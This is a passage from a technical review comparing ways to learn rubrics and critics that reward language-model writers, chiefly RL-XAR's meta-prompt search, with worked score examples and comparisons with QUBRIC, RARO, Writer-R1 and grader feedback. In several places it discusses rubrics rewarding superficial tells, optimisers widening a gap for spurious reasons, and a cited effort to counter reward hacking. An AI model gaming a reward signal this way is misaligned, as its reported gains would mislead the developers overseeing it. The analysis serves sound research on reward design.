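A developer can also change the pairs. After their early failure, Xia and colleagues gave two models the same opening of a story, showed only one of them the human continuation, and treated that model's version as the better text. Both versions are machine-written, so the usual signs of generated prose can't distinguish them. In a second design, they kept the human story as the better text and had a model rewrite one aspect of it, such as the ending, to produce the worse one. In a third design, they paired human stories and treated the one with more readers as better, though readership measures popularity more than craft.

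These designs depend on assumptions too. The researchers checked the first two on only 20 samples each. A guided model may also copy the plot of the human story but none of its style, and the rubric learned from that pair would then be about plot.

Developers who keep the direct human–model pairs can at least test how much of the gap depends on wording. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether reward models might be choosing answers by their style. The researchers paraphrased the answers and scored them again, and the models' preferences largely stayed the same. For RL-XAR, a developer could have one model paraphrase both the human and the generated passage, then compare the scores.

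For prose, this check is conclusive only if the gap remains after paraphrasing. The gap then can't come just from punctuation or word choice, because both passages now share the paraphrasing model's style. If the gap disappears, the rubric may have been rewarding mannerisms, or the paraphrase may have ruined some good sentences.

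## Learning the rubric from the score gap

Once the pairs are ready, a developer can search for criteria that score the expert texts higher. Papers on different subjects may need different criteria, so Li and colleagues look for a good meta-prompt rather than one fixed rubric. A meta-prompt is the instruction a language model follows to write a rubric for each passage. A meta-prompt learned from a few dozen pairs can then supply rubrics for the thousands of passages used to train the writer.

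### The objective

Li and colleagues describe their objective in words, which translate into this formula:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[S\big(h_i,\,G(m,c_i)\big)-S\big(y_i,\,G(m,c_i)\big)\Big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $m$ | a candidate meta-prompt; $m^*$ is the best one |
| $N$ | the number of pairs |
| $c_i$ | the context of pair $i$, such as a paper with one section removed |
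| $h_i$ | the expert's text for that context |
| $y_i$ | the model's text for the same context |
| $G(m,c_i)$ | the rubric that a language model writes after reading the meta-prompt and the context |
| $S$ | the judge's score for a text under that rubric, from 0 to 10 |

The expression to the right of "arg max" is the expert-model gap. The search changes only $m$. The texts, the judge and the model that writes the rubrics stay fixed, and this stage involves no network training.

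The gap is an average, so it can be positive even when the expert text loses most of the pairs. If the expert text wins four pairs out of ten by 8 points each and loses the other six by 1 point each, the gap is +2.6, even though the model's text scored higher in 60% of the pairs. A developer should also count how many pairs the expert text wins.

The formula also depends only on the difference between the scores, so an expert score of 3 and a model score of 0 give the same gap as 10 and 7. The optimiser (the language model that rewrites the meta-prompt) can therefore widen the gap by making the criteria harsher wherever the model is weak, without identifying anything the expert does well. Low scores are not a problem in themselves, because GRPO compares a writer's drafts only with one another. But if nearly every draft scores close to zero, the scores differ too little for the writer to learn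 from them.

### One iteration of the loop

For each pair, the rubric-writing model reads the current meta-prompt and the context, then returns four to six criteria with weights that add up to 1. Each criterion has a description of up to about 120 words that explains what earns full marks, what loses marks and what the points on the scale mean. The judge reads the descriptions in full and marks each text on one criterion at a time. A program then calculates the weighted mean of the marks.

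The program then multiplies this mean by the length penalty, which falls from 1 to 0 as a text moves outside the permitted 88% to 115% of the target length. Li and colleagues say that the penalty decays quadratically, which could mean either $1-(d/0.2)^2$ or $(1-d/0.2)^2$, where $d$ is the distance outside the permitted range as a fraction of the target length. The choice makes a large difference for a draft that is slightly too long, as these figures for a 300-word target show.

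| Draft length | Share of target | $1-(d/0.2)^2$ | $(1-d/0.2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 words | 110% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 354 words | 118% | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 375 words | 125% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 405 words | 135% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expert text sets the target length, so the length penalty never lowers its score. The penalty can only lower the model's score, so a model that often misses the target widens the gap for a reason unrelated to its prose. The gap before the penalty is therefore worth recording too.

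After scoring, the optimiser receives the current guidance, the average scores for the training pairs and a short entry for each pair, starting with those where the expert text lost by the most. Each entry gives the two scores, the length penalties, the names and weights of the criteria, and one line from the judge explaining each score. The optimiser's task is to identify why expert texts are losing and rewrite the guidance to widen the gap in their favour "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

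Nothing in the loop checks whether the optimiser has followed that last instruction, but the researchers do restrict its input. They don't give it the texts themselves, the papers, the full descriptions of the criteria, the marks on individual criteria or anything from the validation set. Without the passages, the optimiser can't count semicolons, for example, so it has fewer ways to find a superficial tell, though the judge could still mention one in its explanation. The drawback is that the judge's one-line explanations are the optimiser's only evidence about the prose, so if the judge misdescribes a passage, the optimiser will write guidance to correct a fault that isn't there.

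The guidance also has a limit of about 1,600 words, and the program cuts off anything beyond 12,000 characters. The limit forces the optimiser to merge or drop rules. Otherwise, it could add a rule for every pair the expert lost until the guidance fitted the 32 training examples and little else. A fixed ending, which the optimiser can't edit, sets the output format and the length of the rubric. The optimiser wrote its own length rules anyway, so the learned meta-prompt asks for four to five criteria in one place and four to six in another.

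After a fixed number of iterations, the researchers keep the best version of the rubric. For papers, they print the rubric from the fifth iteration, which had the largest validation gap. If they chose it for that reason, its gap is the largest of seven or eight noisy measurements and is probably a little too large. The usual remedy is to measure the gap again on a fresh test set, but the paper task doesn't have one.

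### One pair scored under two rubrics

Suppose the original introduction to a paper has 300 words and the model's version has 330, so neither loses marks for length. The first rubric below follows the instructions in the initial meta-prompt. The second has the criteria and weights of the learned rubric used earlier to score an introduction. The marks are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Expert's mark | Model's mark |
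|---|---|---|---|
| **First rubric** | | | |
| Explains the proposed method | 0.35 | 3 | 8 |
| States the main results | 0.25 | 2 | 9 |
| Covers the named earlier systems | 0.20 | 4 | 7 |
| Is clear and well organised | 0.20 | 7 | 8 |
| Score | | 3.75 | 8.05 |
| **Learned rubric** | | | |
| Scope discipline | 0.40 | 5 | 2 |
| Selective synthesis | 0.30 | 6 | 3 |
| Conciseness | 0.20 | 5 | 4 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 5 | 3 |
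| Score | | 5.30 | 2.80 |

Under the first rubric, the expert loses marks for leaving the method and the results to later sections, and the gap is −4.3. The judge might explain the expert's score by noting that the introduction omits the main findings. If the same complaint recurs across expert texts, the optimiser can infer that the rubrics take marks off for omission and change the guidance to permit it.

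Under the learned rubric, the model's sentences about the method and the results count as material from other sections, which lowers its scope mark to 2. The gap becomes +2.5, a change of 6.8 points for the same texts. The fall in the model's score accounts for 5.25 of those points.

### The run on scientific papers

The real run looked much like this. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, served as the optimiser for seven iterations, while Muse Spark 1.1 filled every other role. Li and colleagues report these averages for the validation sections:

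| | Before learning | After learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert score | 3.4 | 5.0 | +1.6 |
| Model score | 7.6 | 2.7 | −4.9 |
| Gap | −4.2 | +2.76 | +6.96 |

The gap became positive at the fourth iteration and peaked at the fifth. The validation gap roughly followed the training gap throughout, so the guidance also worked on papers the optimiser had no information about. However, there were only five validation papers, selected in the same way as the training papers.

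The final averages differ by 2.3 points (5.0 minus 2.7), which is almost half a point off the reported final gap, too much for rounding to explain. The averages may come from the last iteration and the gap from the peak, but the paper doesn't say. Either way, the gap widened mostly because of lower scores for Muse Spark, which account for between 70% and 77% of the change.

The expert sections still got only half marks on average. Muse Spark had rated these papers highly, so a rubric that described how such authors write should have scored them higher. Many of the expert sections probably break the learned rules too, just less often than the model's do. If so, the rubric shows which way the experts differ from Muse Spark, and a writer that followed every rule would go well beyond what the experts do.

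The other two runs started with a better gap or gained less. For stories, the validation gap was already +0.16 under the initial meta-prompt and rose to +2.77 around the third iteration. For Wikipedia, it peaked at +1.07, also around the third iteration. The papers run's initial gap of −4.2 is therefore not typical of unlearned rubrics, and much of it is due to the wording of that run's initial meta-prompt.

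### What the learned rubric rewards

The initial meta-prompt asked for criteria specific to each paper. Sections that restated material from the whole paper scored highly on the resulting checklists. Li and colleagues call such a section a "mini-paper".

The learned meta-prompt reverses this. Its main criterion, with 35% to 40% of the weight, is whether the section keeps to its own purpose. Leaving out important material that belongs elsewhere counts as good judgement. The meta-prompt also sets rules for each type of section.

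| Section | What belongs there | What loses marks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | The contribution and the main findings in broad terms | Methods, formulas, lists of datasets, exact results |
| Introduction | The gap in existing work and a sketch of the contribution | Details of architecture or training, exact results, a preview of the method |
| Related work | Earlier work only | Any mention of the authors' own method or results |
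| Conclusion | Lessons and implications | New claims, details of the method, lists of results, long plans for future work |

One minor detail from another section caps the scope mark at 5, and a preview of the method or a list of results caps it at 2. The learned meta-prompt adds a second deduction under selective synthesis if the detail makes the narrative look stronger, and the descriptions of conciseness and precision both mention misplaced technical detail. A single stray result can therefore lower the marks for all four criteria. These criteria are far from the separable ones that Chen and colleagues ask for, and the overlap helps to explain why the model's average fell so far.

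Some of these rules describe good writing. Most editors would cut a list of every hyperparameter from an introduction, for example. Other rules are hard to defend as general standards. Medical journals generally expect an abstract to give the main result with its numbers, and "accuracy rose by 12 points" is more informative than "accuracy improved". Reviewers often most want to know how a paper's method differs from earlier ones, and a related-work section can't explain this without mentioning the method.

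*Aligning Autoresearch* itself breaks the rules in ways few readers would call faults. Its opening overview of a method for training coding agents gives exact benchmark scores, and its related-work section on RL-XAR explains what RL-XAR contributes.

The objective helps explain why the rules are so strict. Muse Spark put too much into every section, so a complete ban on certain details lowered its scores a great deal. The ban also lowered the scores of some expert sections, but the gap still widened as long as the model's scores fell more. The formula doesn't favour a moderate rule over an extreme one that separates the two sources equally well. Under the learned guidance, a generic passage also loses nothing on scope if it contains only what belongs there, which leaves room for vague writing.

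The initial meta-prompt is a weak baseline because it plainly called for paper-specific content. A person who read a few of its rubrics might have noticed the problem and deleted the instruction. Li and colleagues don't compare the learned meta-prompt with one edited this way, so it isn't clear how much of the seven-point change required a search. Deleting the instruction might not have been enough, since the judges that compared sections without a rubric also preferred the model's versions. The final gap of +2.76 is the better measure of what the search achieved because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

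The learned criteria also settled into a small set that varied little from paper to paper, which weakens the reason for generating a new rubric for every passage. For papers, a fixed rubric for each type of section, which a person could read and correct once, might work nearly as well.

### Choosing the optimiser

Before RL-XAR, developers had used language models to rewrite a grader's instructions. In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) had a second model refine the reward model's prompt throughout training, partly to counter reward hacking. The RL-XAR loop also depends on a second model, and some models do the job much better than others.

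Li and colleagues tried three optimisers on the paper task, with three runs each. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found rubrics with a positive gap, but Muse Spark 1.1 struggled. The researchers expect weaker models to do worse still. Muse Spark may instead have struggled because it had also written the competing sections. A model that tends to cram a whole paper into its introduction may not recognise this as a fault when writing the guidance. The comparison can't separate this explanation from weaker ability.

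The paper also reports results for several learned meta-prompts with four different judges. The table below shows the expert-model gaps, with Muse Spark as the competing writer. The second row includes the paper gap of +2.76 from the main run.

| Task | Optimiser | Judge during learning | GPT-5.6 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Opus 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | +0.52 | +0.81 | +0.85 | +0.81 |
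| Papers | Kimi K2.6 | Muse Spark 1.1 | +1.65 | +2.76 | +1.95 | +2.15 |
| Papers | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | +1.79 | +1.35 | +0.84 | +1.18 |
| Stories | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | +4.69 | +1.77 | +1.91 | −0.29 |
| Stories | Kimi K2.6 | Muse Spark 1.1 | +4.52 | +2.77 | +2.22 | −0.80 |
| Wikipedia | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | +2.57 | +0.91 | +1.09 | +0.39 |
| Wikipedia | Kimi K2.6 | Muse Spark 1.1 | +2.64 | +1.07 | +1.10 | −1.16 |

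The first two rows compare the optimisers directly, because both used Muse Spark as the judge during learning. Kimi's rubrics produced gaps at least twice as wide as those from Opus 5, whichever model did the final scoring. But when Opus 5 worked with scores and explanations from GPT-5.6, its rubrics did better with three of the four judges and about the same with the fourth. So the quality of the feedback may matter as much as the choice of optimiser. On stories and Wikipedia, the two optimisers worked with different judges, so those rows can't show which was better.

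The best optimiser may also depend on how long the search runs. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent has to learn the preferences of a judge with a hidden rubric from a limited number of scores. Claude Fable 5 did best when it could obtain only a few scores, but it didn't improve further at the largest budget, where it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who plans a search much longer than seven iterations should compare optimisers at the planned length.

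In early trials, a variant of GEPA did no better than the simple loop. GEPA is a more elaborate search procedure that evolves prompts using written feedback and keeps several promising versions instead of revising just one.

### Choosing the judge

Qwen3.5-27B failed as a judge (last column of the table). It scored the model's stories above the laureates' under both learned rubrics, with an average gap of −0.55, although the same rubrics worked with the three stronger judges.

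Li and colleagues conclude that a weak grader can't detect the gap. That fits the story results, but on papers the same small model scored the expert text higher under all three rubrics. Its average gap was +1.38, slightly more than GPT-5.6's +1.32. The difference between stories and papers probably comes from what the criteria require. Most models can tell whether an abstract contains an exact result, but judging whether a continuation keeps up a novelist's voice is much harder. A more detailed rubric may not help a grader that can't recognise that voice.

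On Wikipedia, Qwen3.5-27B scored the human sections 0.39 higher than the model's under the rubrics from Opus 5, but 1.16 lower under those from Kimi. Li and colleagues average the two to −0.39 in their comparison of judges, which hides that the Opus 5 rubrics worked with this judge. A developer limited to a small judge could include it in the optimisation loop, so that the optimiser learns criteria that judge can apply.

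Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, provides some support for that idea, reporting that the rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* brought smaller judge models closer to human preferences. A larger judge wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Shaib and colleagues found that even capable reasoning models failed to identify slop reliably. A judge needs both criteria that cover the right faults and enough ability to recognise them.

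The size of the gap is a poor way to compare judges, however. On stories, GPT-5.6 gave gaps of more than 4.5 points under both rubrics, while Muse Spark and the larger Qwen model gave about 2 to 3. GPT-5.6 may be better at recognising good fiction, or it may simply use more of the scale. A judge that marks from 1 to 9 will produce a wider gap than one that marks from 4 to 7, even if they rank every pair the same way. Since GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, a wider scale helps only if the judge's random errors don't grow with it. The share of pairs in which the expert text scores higher would be more informative, ideally with the variation between repeated scorings.

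The larger Qwen model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, supplied the rewards for training the writer. The researchers partly blame this judge for the writer's small improvement on Wikipedia. The judge's score gap there was about the same as Muse Spark's but less than half of GPT-5.6's, so the explanation is plausible but not certain.

### Whether rubrics carry over to another judge

A rubric that works only with the judge used to learn it may depend on that judge's quirks. The results in the table are fairly reassuring. Every rubric learned with Muse Spark kept a positive gap when GPT-5.6 did the scoring, and every rubric learned with GPT-5.6 kept one when Muse Spark did. The three stronger judges agreed on the sign of the gap in all seven rows.

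The rubrics seem to fit their original judge to some extent. The gap for Kimi's paper rubrics fell from +2.76 to +1.65 when GPT-5.6 replaced Muse Spark as the judge. The gap for the rubrics that Opus 5 learned with GPT-5.6 fell from +1.79 to +1.35 when Muse Spark replaced GPT-5.6. Part of each drop could come from the judges using the scale differently, but in both rows the largest gap came from the judge used in learning.

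Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues found that language models judging literature reviews can agree with each other more than with experts. Judges given the same instruction to penalise exact results in an abstract will all do so. Their agreement shows that the instruction is clear, but readers who know the field need to judge whether it is a good one.

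### Blind rubrics and rubrics based on the expert text

All the rubrics described so far are blind, meaning the model that writes them sees the context but not the expert text. Li and colleagues compare blind rubrics with what they call ground-truth rubrics, which the model writes after reading the expert text. The comparison uses the paper task, again with Muse Spark as the competing writer.

| Judge | Blind, training | Blind, validation | Ground-truth, training | Ground-truth, validation |
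|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.69 | +1.79 | +2.57 | +2.49 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +1.17 | +1.35 | +1.99 | +2.51 |

Ground-truth rubrics give a wider gap than blind rubrics in every case. On the validation sections, the gap from blind rubrics is 72% as wide with GPT-5.6 and 54% as wide with Muse Spark, which is quite good for criteria written without knowing what the author said.

The wider gap alone is not a reason to prefer ground-truth rubrics. A model that has read the expert's introduction can include a criterion for the particular comparison that opens it, which only the expert text is likely to contain. Such a criterion raises the expert's score without describing anything that makes the introduction good. During training, it would reward the writer for guessing the author's choices and penalize drafts with different but equally effective openings.

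This problem is less serious when a good text has to share more with the original. Reference answers helped Gunjal and colleagues in medicine, but blind rubrics are safer for fiction. A paper's related-work section is somewhere in between, since any good version must discuss the closest earlier systems but can group them in many ways.

Ground-truth rubrics also depend more on the quality of each expert text. If an expert passage is clumsy, a blind rubric for that context can still reward good writing, whereas a ground-truth rubric may require the clumsiness. Li and colleagues note that ground-truth rubrics probably make sense only with high-quality human text, and they leave the choice between the two kinds to further study. Settling it would require training two writers, one on each kind of rubric, and having expert readers compare their work without knowing which is which.

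## Other ways to learn criteria from better and worse text

RL-XAR needs expert examples of the kind of writing the developer wants, and these are scarce for some tasks. For example, companies seldom publish their best internal reports. Other methods take the standard from a stronger model, a grader's comments on the writer's drafts, or the request itself. Another method uses expert text to train a critic but doesn't produce written criteria.

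### A stronger model's answer

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, take the standard from a stronger model, called the teacher. For each request, a language model reads the teacher's answer next to the writer's own and builds a rubric from the differences. It works in four steps:

1. It turns each explicit requirement in the request into a criterion.
2. It finds content that the teacher included and the writer left out.
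3. It notes the content that both answers share.
4. It splits broad criteria into parts that a judge can check one at a time.

Essential criteria have a weight of 3 and optional ones a weight of 1, and the judge marks each as passed or failed. The reward for general instructions combines this rubric with a second one, which covers matters such as safety and formatting and stays the same for every request:

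$$R = 0.3\,\frac{\sum_g w_g s_g}{\sum_g w_g} + 0.7\,\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $g$ runs over the general criteria and $i$ over those for the particular request.

Two good answers to a broad question may have little in common, which makes the contrast between them uninformative. The researchers therefore first narrow each request to one or two points from the teachers' answers. For example, a question about safe testosterone levels became a case about a powerlifter's blood test. On ten of the 13 criteria for that version, some of the four sample answers passed and others failed. A careless rewrite produced a question about what a particular medical guideline recommended. Every answer failed all six of its criteria, so GRPO had nothing to learn from.

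Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 rewritten requests. Its creative-writing score on ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs, rose from 51.6 to 58.9. With rubrics based on the teacher's answer alone, the score reached only 53.9, so most of the gain depended on using the writer's answer too. The gain also depended on narrowing the requests, since the score stayed at 51.6 when the researchers only reworded them.

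The creative-writing result is hard to interpret because the narrowing is supposed to leave each request with one definite core answer, and a short story doesn't have one. The benchmark score also doesn't show whether readers would like the stories. In the study's human check of 100 pass-or-fail marks, the judge that supplied the training rewards agreed with the annotators on 83, and 16 of its 17 errors were passes it should not have given.

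The rubric-writing model has seen the better answer, so its rubrics can reward lucky guesses about that answer's content, as ground-truth rubrics can. If the teacher and the weaker model both pad their paragraphs, comparing them won't produce a criterion against padding. If only the teacher has a bad habit, the rubric may reward it. QUBRIC is a reasonable choice for explanations and advice, where a weaker model leaves out things that a stronger one knows, but a poor choice for removing slop unless the teacher's prose is free of it.

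### A grader's marks and comments

Experts can usually judge a draft faster than they can write a good one, but not fast enough to mark every draft in a training run. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, try to train models with far fewer expert judgements. An expert marks a sample of drafts and explains each mark. The researchers use those explanations to improve a weaker, cheaper judge, which then scores the remaining drafts.

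The expert in their experiments was a language model. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans for AI alignment research. The results therefore show how well a weak judge can learn a strong model's preferences, but not whether people would think the stories had improved.

For the story task, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on topics of one to five words, and was also the weak judge. To make a rubric, Opus read ten stories along with its own assessments and the weak judge's, then wrote guidance for the weak judge. The researchers generated 20 rubrics this way and combined the three that brought the weak judge's assessments closest to Opus's.

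Their measure of closeness follows from the way GRPO works. A small training step makes each draft more or less likely in proportion to its advantage under the judge, $A_{\text{judge}}$. The expert's average score then changes by roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the score the expert would give. If the drafts the judge favours are also the ones the expert scores highly, the change is positive. The researchers therefore took 16 stories on each of 50 topics, correlated the two graders' advantages within each topic and averaged the results. A high correlation helped them to choose between similar rubrics, but it guaranteed nothing. Later in training, the expert's scores sometimes fell even while the correlation was positive.

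The expert-model gap compares human text with the model's, whereas this correlation compares the writer's drafts with one another, as GRPO does during training. A rubric could produce a wide gap and still rank the writer's drafts badly, or it could have a good correlation and still have a bias against human prose like the one in the literature-review study. A developer with expert text could measure both the gap and the correlation.

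When Opus 4.1 scored every story, training raised the average mark by 39 points out of 100. The table shows how much of that gain the cheaper set-ups achieved.

| Judge during training | Share of the 39-point gain | Stories that Opus had to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the expert's original instructions | 8% | Only enough to check progress |
| Qwen3-8B with rubrics | Up to 35% | About 1 in 50 |
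| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on a small set of Opus's assessments | About 80% | As few as 1 in 20 |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on a large set | 100% | About 1 in 3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 100% | All |

The rubrics captured only about a third of what the writer could have learned from Opus. The researchers rewrote them when the scores Opus gave began to fall, but the later versions added little. Separate rubrics for each story topic barely helped, although the researchers didn't search for the best ones. This result and the near-uniform criteria that RL-XAR learned for papers both suggest that one rubric per genre may be enough.

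Even the rubric method used about 3,000 graded stories. It used most of them to choose between rubrics and check the writer's progress, since each rubric drew on only ten. At ten minutes per story, an editor would need 500 hours to grade them all, which is feasible for a company but not for a small research group.

Rubrics gave no advantage on the research plans. Claude Haiku 4.5, serving as the weak judge, achieved 39% of the possible gain with ordinary instructions and about 35% with rubrics. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so a difference this small may be due to chance. They suggest that more capable models may need less explicit guidance. But Haiku and the expert come from the same developer and may already have had similar preferences. A human editor's standards could be further from a model's defaults, and a rubric would then add more.

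The fine-tuning results suggest that comments are more useful than scores for training a judge. A judge trained only to predict Opus's scores became unreliable within 200 training steps every time the researchers updated it. A judge trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. An editor could therefore spend more effort explaining what is wrong with a draft and less choosing between a 62 and a 65.

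With expert-model pairs, a rubric can succeed by detecting who wrote each text. Grading drafts also avoids this problem, because all the stories come from the same writer. The approach is therefore attractive when good examples are old, scarce or full of irrelevant conventions, but qualified readers are available. A rubric is the better choice if those readers want to inspect the standard, but fine-tuning a judge looks much more effective if they mainly want the writer to meet it.

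### A critic instead of a rubric

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2026), in *Escaping the Verifier*, learn from expert answers without putting the standard into words. In their method, RARO, one language model plays both the writer and a critic. The critic sees an expert's answer and the writer's answer to the same request, reasons about them, and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards are

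$$R_{\text{critic}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it picks the expert's answer}\\ \tau_{\text{critic}} & \text{if it declares a tie}\\ 0 & \text{if it picks the writer's answer}\end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{writer}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the critic picks the writer's answer}\\ \tau_{\text{writer}} & \text{if it declares a tie}\\ 0 & \text{if it picks the expert's answer}\end{cases}$$

For poetry, the researchers set the rewards for a tie to $\tau_{\text{critic}} = 0.5$ and $\tau_{\text{writer}} = 0.6$. A critic that can't tell the poems apart gets 0.5 on average by guessing and exactly 0.5 by declaring a tie, so declaring a tie doesn't lower its expected reward. The writer gets 0.6 from the tie instead of a random 0 or 1. GRPO trains the model in both roles.

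The mathematics behind RARO is close to that of RL-XAR. Cai and colleagues start with a simpler critic that scores one answer at a time, and ask how to adjust it so that a writer trained on its scores becomes more likely to produce the expert answers. If $r_\phi$ is the critic's score and $\phi$ stands for its network weights, the adjustment follows

$$\nabla_\phi L = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{writer}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

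where $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the writer's reference copy. The bracket is the direction that raises scores for expert answers and lowers them for the writer's, which is the direction that widens the expert-model gap. RL-XAR widens the same gap by rewriting instructions in English, while RARO changes the weights of a network. The simpler critic proved unstable in practice, because it had less and less to go on as the writer improved. Showing it both answers gave it a fixed point of comparison.

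Both methods descend from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains one network to produce samples, such as images, and a second to tell them from real ones, so that each improves in response to the other. In 2016, Ho and Ermon applied the idea to imitating expert behaviour. RL-XAR is less closely related because its rubric stays fixed while the writer trains, though a developer can learn a new one for the next round.

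Cai and colleagues tested RARO on about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a short request to match each poem, and it also judged the model's poems against the published ones for 256 requests. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model won 1.2% of the comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same poems raised this to 5.9%, and RARO raised it to 25.0%. Smaller models gained less from RARO, reaching 7.8% with 1.5 billion parameters and 17.2% with 3 billion.

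RARO therefore seems to learn more from the same poems than direct imitation does. The quality of the poems it generates is less clear, because the figures depend on GPT-5's preferences. GPT-5 may also have recognised some of the published poems, which would have made the writer's win rate too low.

RL-XAR's criteria are much easier to inspect than RARO's critic. Anyone can read a rule that bans exact results from abstracts and object to it. RARO's critic writes out its reasoning, but Cai and colleagues say it is hard to extract a compact and stable rubric from it. The critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. If the writer model picks up an odd mannerism under RARO, a developer can't correct it by deleting a criterion.

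The two approaches are more evenly matched on surface tells. RARO rewards its critic for identifying the expert by any means, so the critic can rely on semicolons if experts use more of them, and nobody reads its rules to catch this. But a critic that keeps learning also penalises overshooting, which a fixed rubric may not. RL-XAR's fiction writer, for example, ended up with much longer sentences than the human authors. A rubric that favours longer sentences can keep rewarding them beyond the authors' average. A good critic would spot sentences that are too long as easily as ones that are too short, so the writer would do best to match that average. The critic would then have to find another difference.

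This pressure to match means the writer has to copy whatever distinguishes the experts' text, including dated spelling or stray marks from a scanned page. The writer also gains nothing from producing a better poem than the expert's if the critic can still tell which is which. A rubric with sound criteria could reward a text that improves on the original.

The maths results show that a critic can learn more than mannerisms. RARO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.2% to 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for a model trained with an answer checker. However, these results are weak evidence about prose, because a maths answer may be as short as "y = x", which gives the critic almost no style to rely on, while poems and novels give it plenty.

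Training a writer and critic against each other can also be unstable. When the researchers trained the critic only on recent answers, it stopped detecting earlier tricks, and the writer learned to cycle through them. They now draw half of the critic's examples from a store of past answers, but the rewards for poetry still oscillated. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with an answer checker, and the method needed more steps because the critic had to learn its task first.

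RARO makes the most sense when expert answers are plentiful, nobody needs to read the criteria, and close imitation of the experts would be a good result. Jia and colleagues' *Writing-Zero* (2025) also trains a writing model on pairwise verdicts, with rewards from a language model trained to compare two pieces of writing.

### Criteria from the request alone

*Writer-R1* uses no better text at all. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the request and works out what a good response would need. Earlier sections would call the result a blind rubric. The model builds it in three steps:

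1. **Discovery.** It proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for this request, with a reason for each. At least half must be specific to the request.
2. **Consolidation.** It merges overlapping proposals and drops minor ones, leaving five to eight.
3. **Scoring.** For each remaining quality, it describes five to eight levels of performance, from clear failure to full success.

Every level covers two points, so a quality with five levels is worth up to 10 points and one with eight is worth up to 16. The reward is the total score divided by the maximum. A quality counts for more simply because the model described more levels for it, which is an odd way to set weights.

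The writing model also takes the rubric as input, both during and after training. A separate small model, RubricGen-4B, generates a rubric for each new request. The writing model first learns to imitate the highest-scoring of five answers from Qwen3-32B, then trains on rewards from the same rubrics, using an algorithm related to GRPO.

On WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks, the 4-billion-parameter writer's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863, and the 8-billion-parameter writer's score rose from 0.713 to 0.871.

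| Training of the 4-billion-parameter writer | Imitation only | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.725 | – |
| Rubric written in a single step | 0.719 | 0.766 |
| Rubric written in three steps | 0.816 | 0.863 |

The three-step procedure made a difference of 0.097 at both stages, which is large for what amounts to more careful prompting. Reinforcement learning added only 0.047, and about three quarters of the total gain came before it began.

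Some of that earlier gain may come from the rubric rather than from learning to write. The trained writer gets a rubric of likely criteria with every request, while the untrained writer gets none, and WritingBench scores answers on criteria specific to the request. The reported comparisons don't include an untrained writer given the rubric, so it isn't clear how much the rubric helps on its own. The small trained writer also outscored Qwen3-32B (0.788), the model that wrote its training answers and supplied its rewards, which suggests that the rubric helps a good deal.

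The human evaluation is more encouraging. Four experts scored anonymised answers on the benchmark's criteria. The average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller writer and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. These gains are almost as large as the automatic ones, so the improvement isn't just a quirk of the automatic grader. But the experts didn't say which answers they would rather read. They also had no human-written answers to compare, so their scores don't show how far either writer still is from expert prose.

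The main weakness of this approach is that it doesn't compare expert text with model text. On scientific papers, rubrics written without learning from expert text scored the model's section above the human one every time. The criteria in *Writer-R1* may be better, but its procedure would not reveal the same fault if they had it. A developer could check by scoring a few dozen pairs of expert and model texts, but could also use those pairs to learn a rubric. Working from the request alone is most useful when the request states most of what matters, such as the audience, format and required content, and when neither expert examples nor qualified graders are available.

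### The methods side by side

| Method | Source of the standard | Form of the criteria | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-XAR | Published expert text | Written rubric for each passage, from a learned meta-prompt | A few dozen text pairs and repeated scoring | May reward features of the source and let the writer overdo them |
| QUBRIC, from Zhang and colleagues | A stronger model's answers | Pass-or-fail checklist for each request | Teacher answers and a rewrite of every request | Can pass on the teacher's bad habits |
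| Online feedback, from Ye and Benton | A grader's marks and comments | Shared rubric or fine-tuned judge | About 3,000 graded drafts with rubrics, more with fine-tuning | Rubrics convey only part of the grader's standard |
| RARO, from Cai and colleagues | Expert answers | None in writing; the critic's network holds them | Many expert answers, and longer and more numerous training steps | Nobody can inspect the criteria, and training on poetry was unsteady |
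| *Writer-R1* | The request alone | Five to eight scored qualities for each request | Roughly seven to ten model calls per rubric | No check that expert text would score well |

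## Training the writer and renewing the rubric

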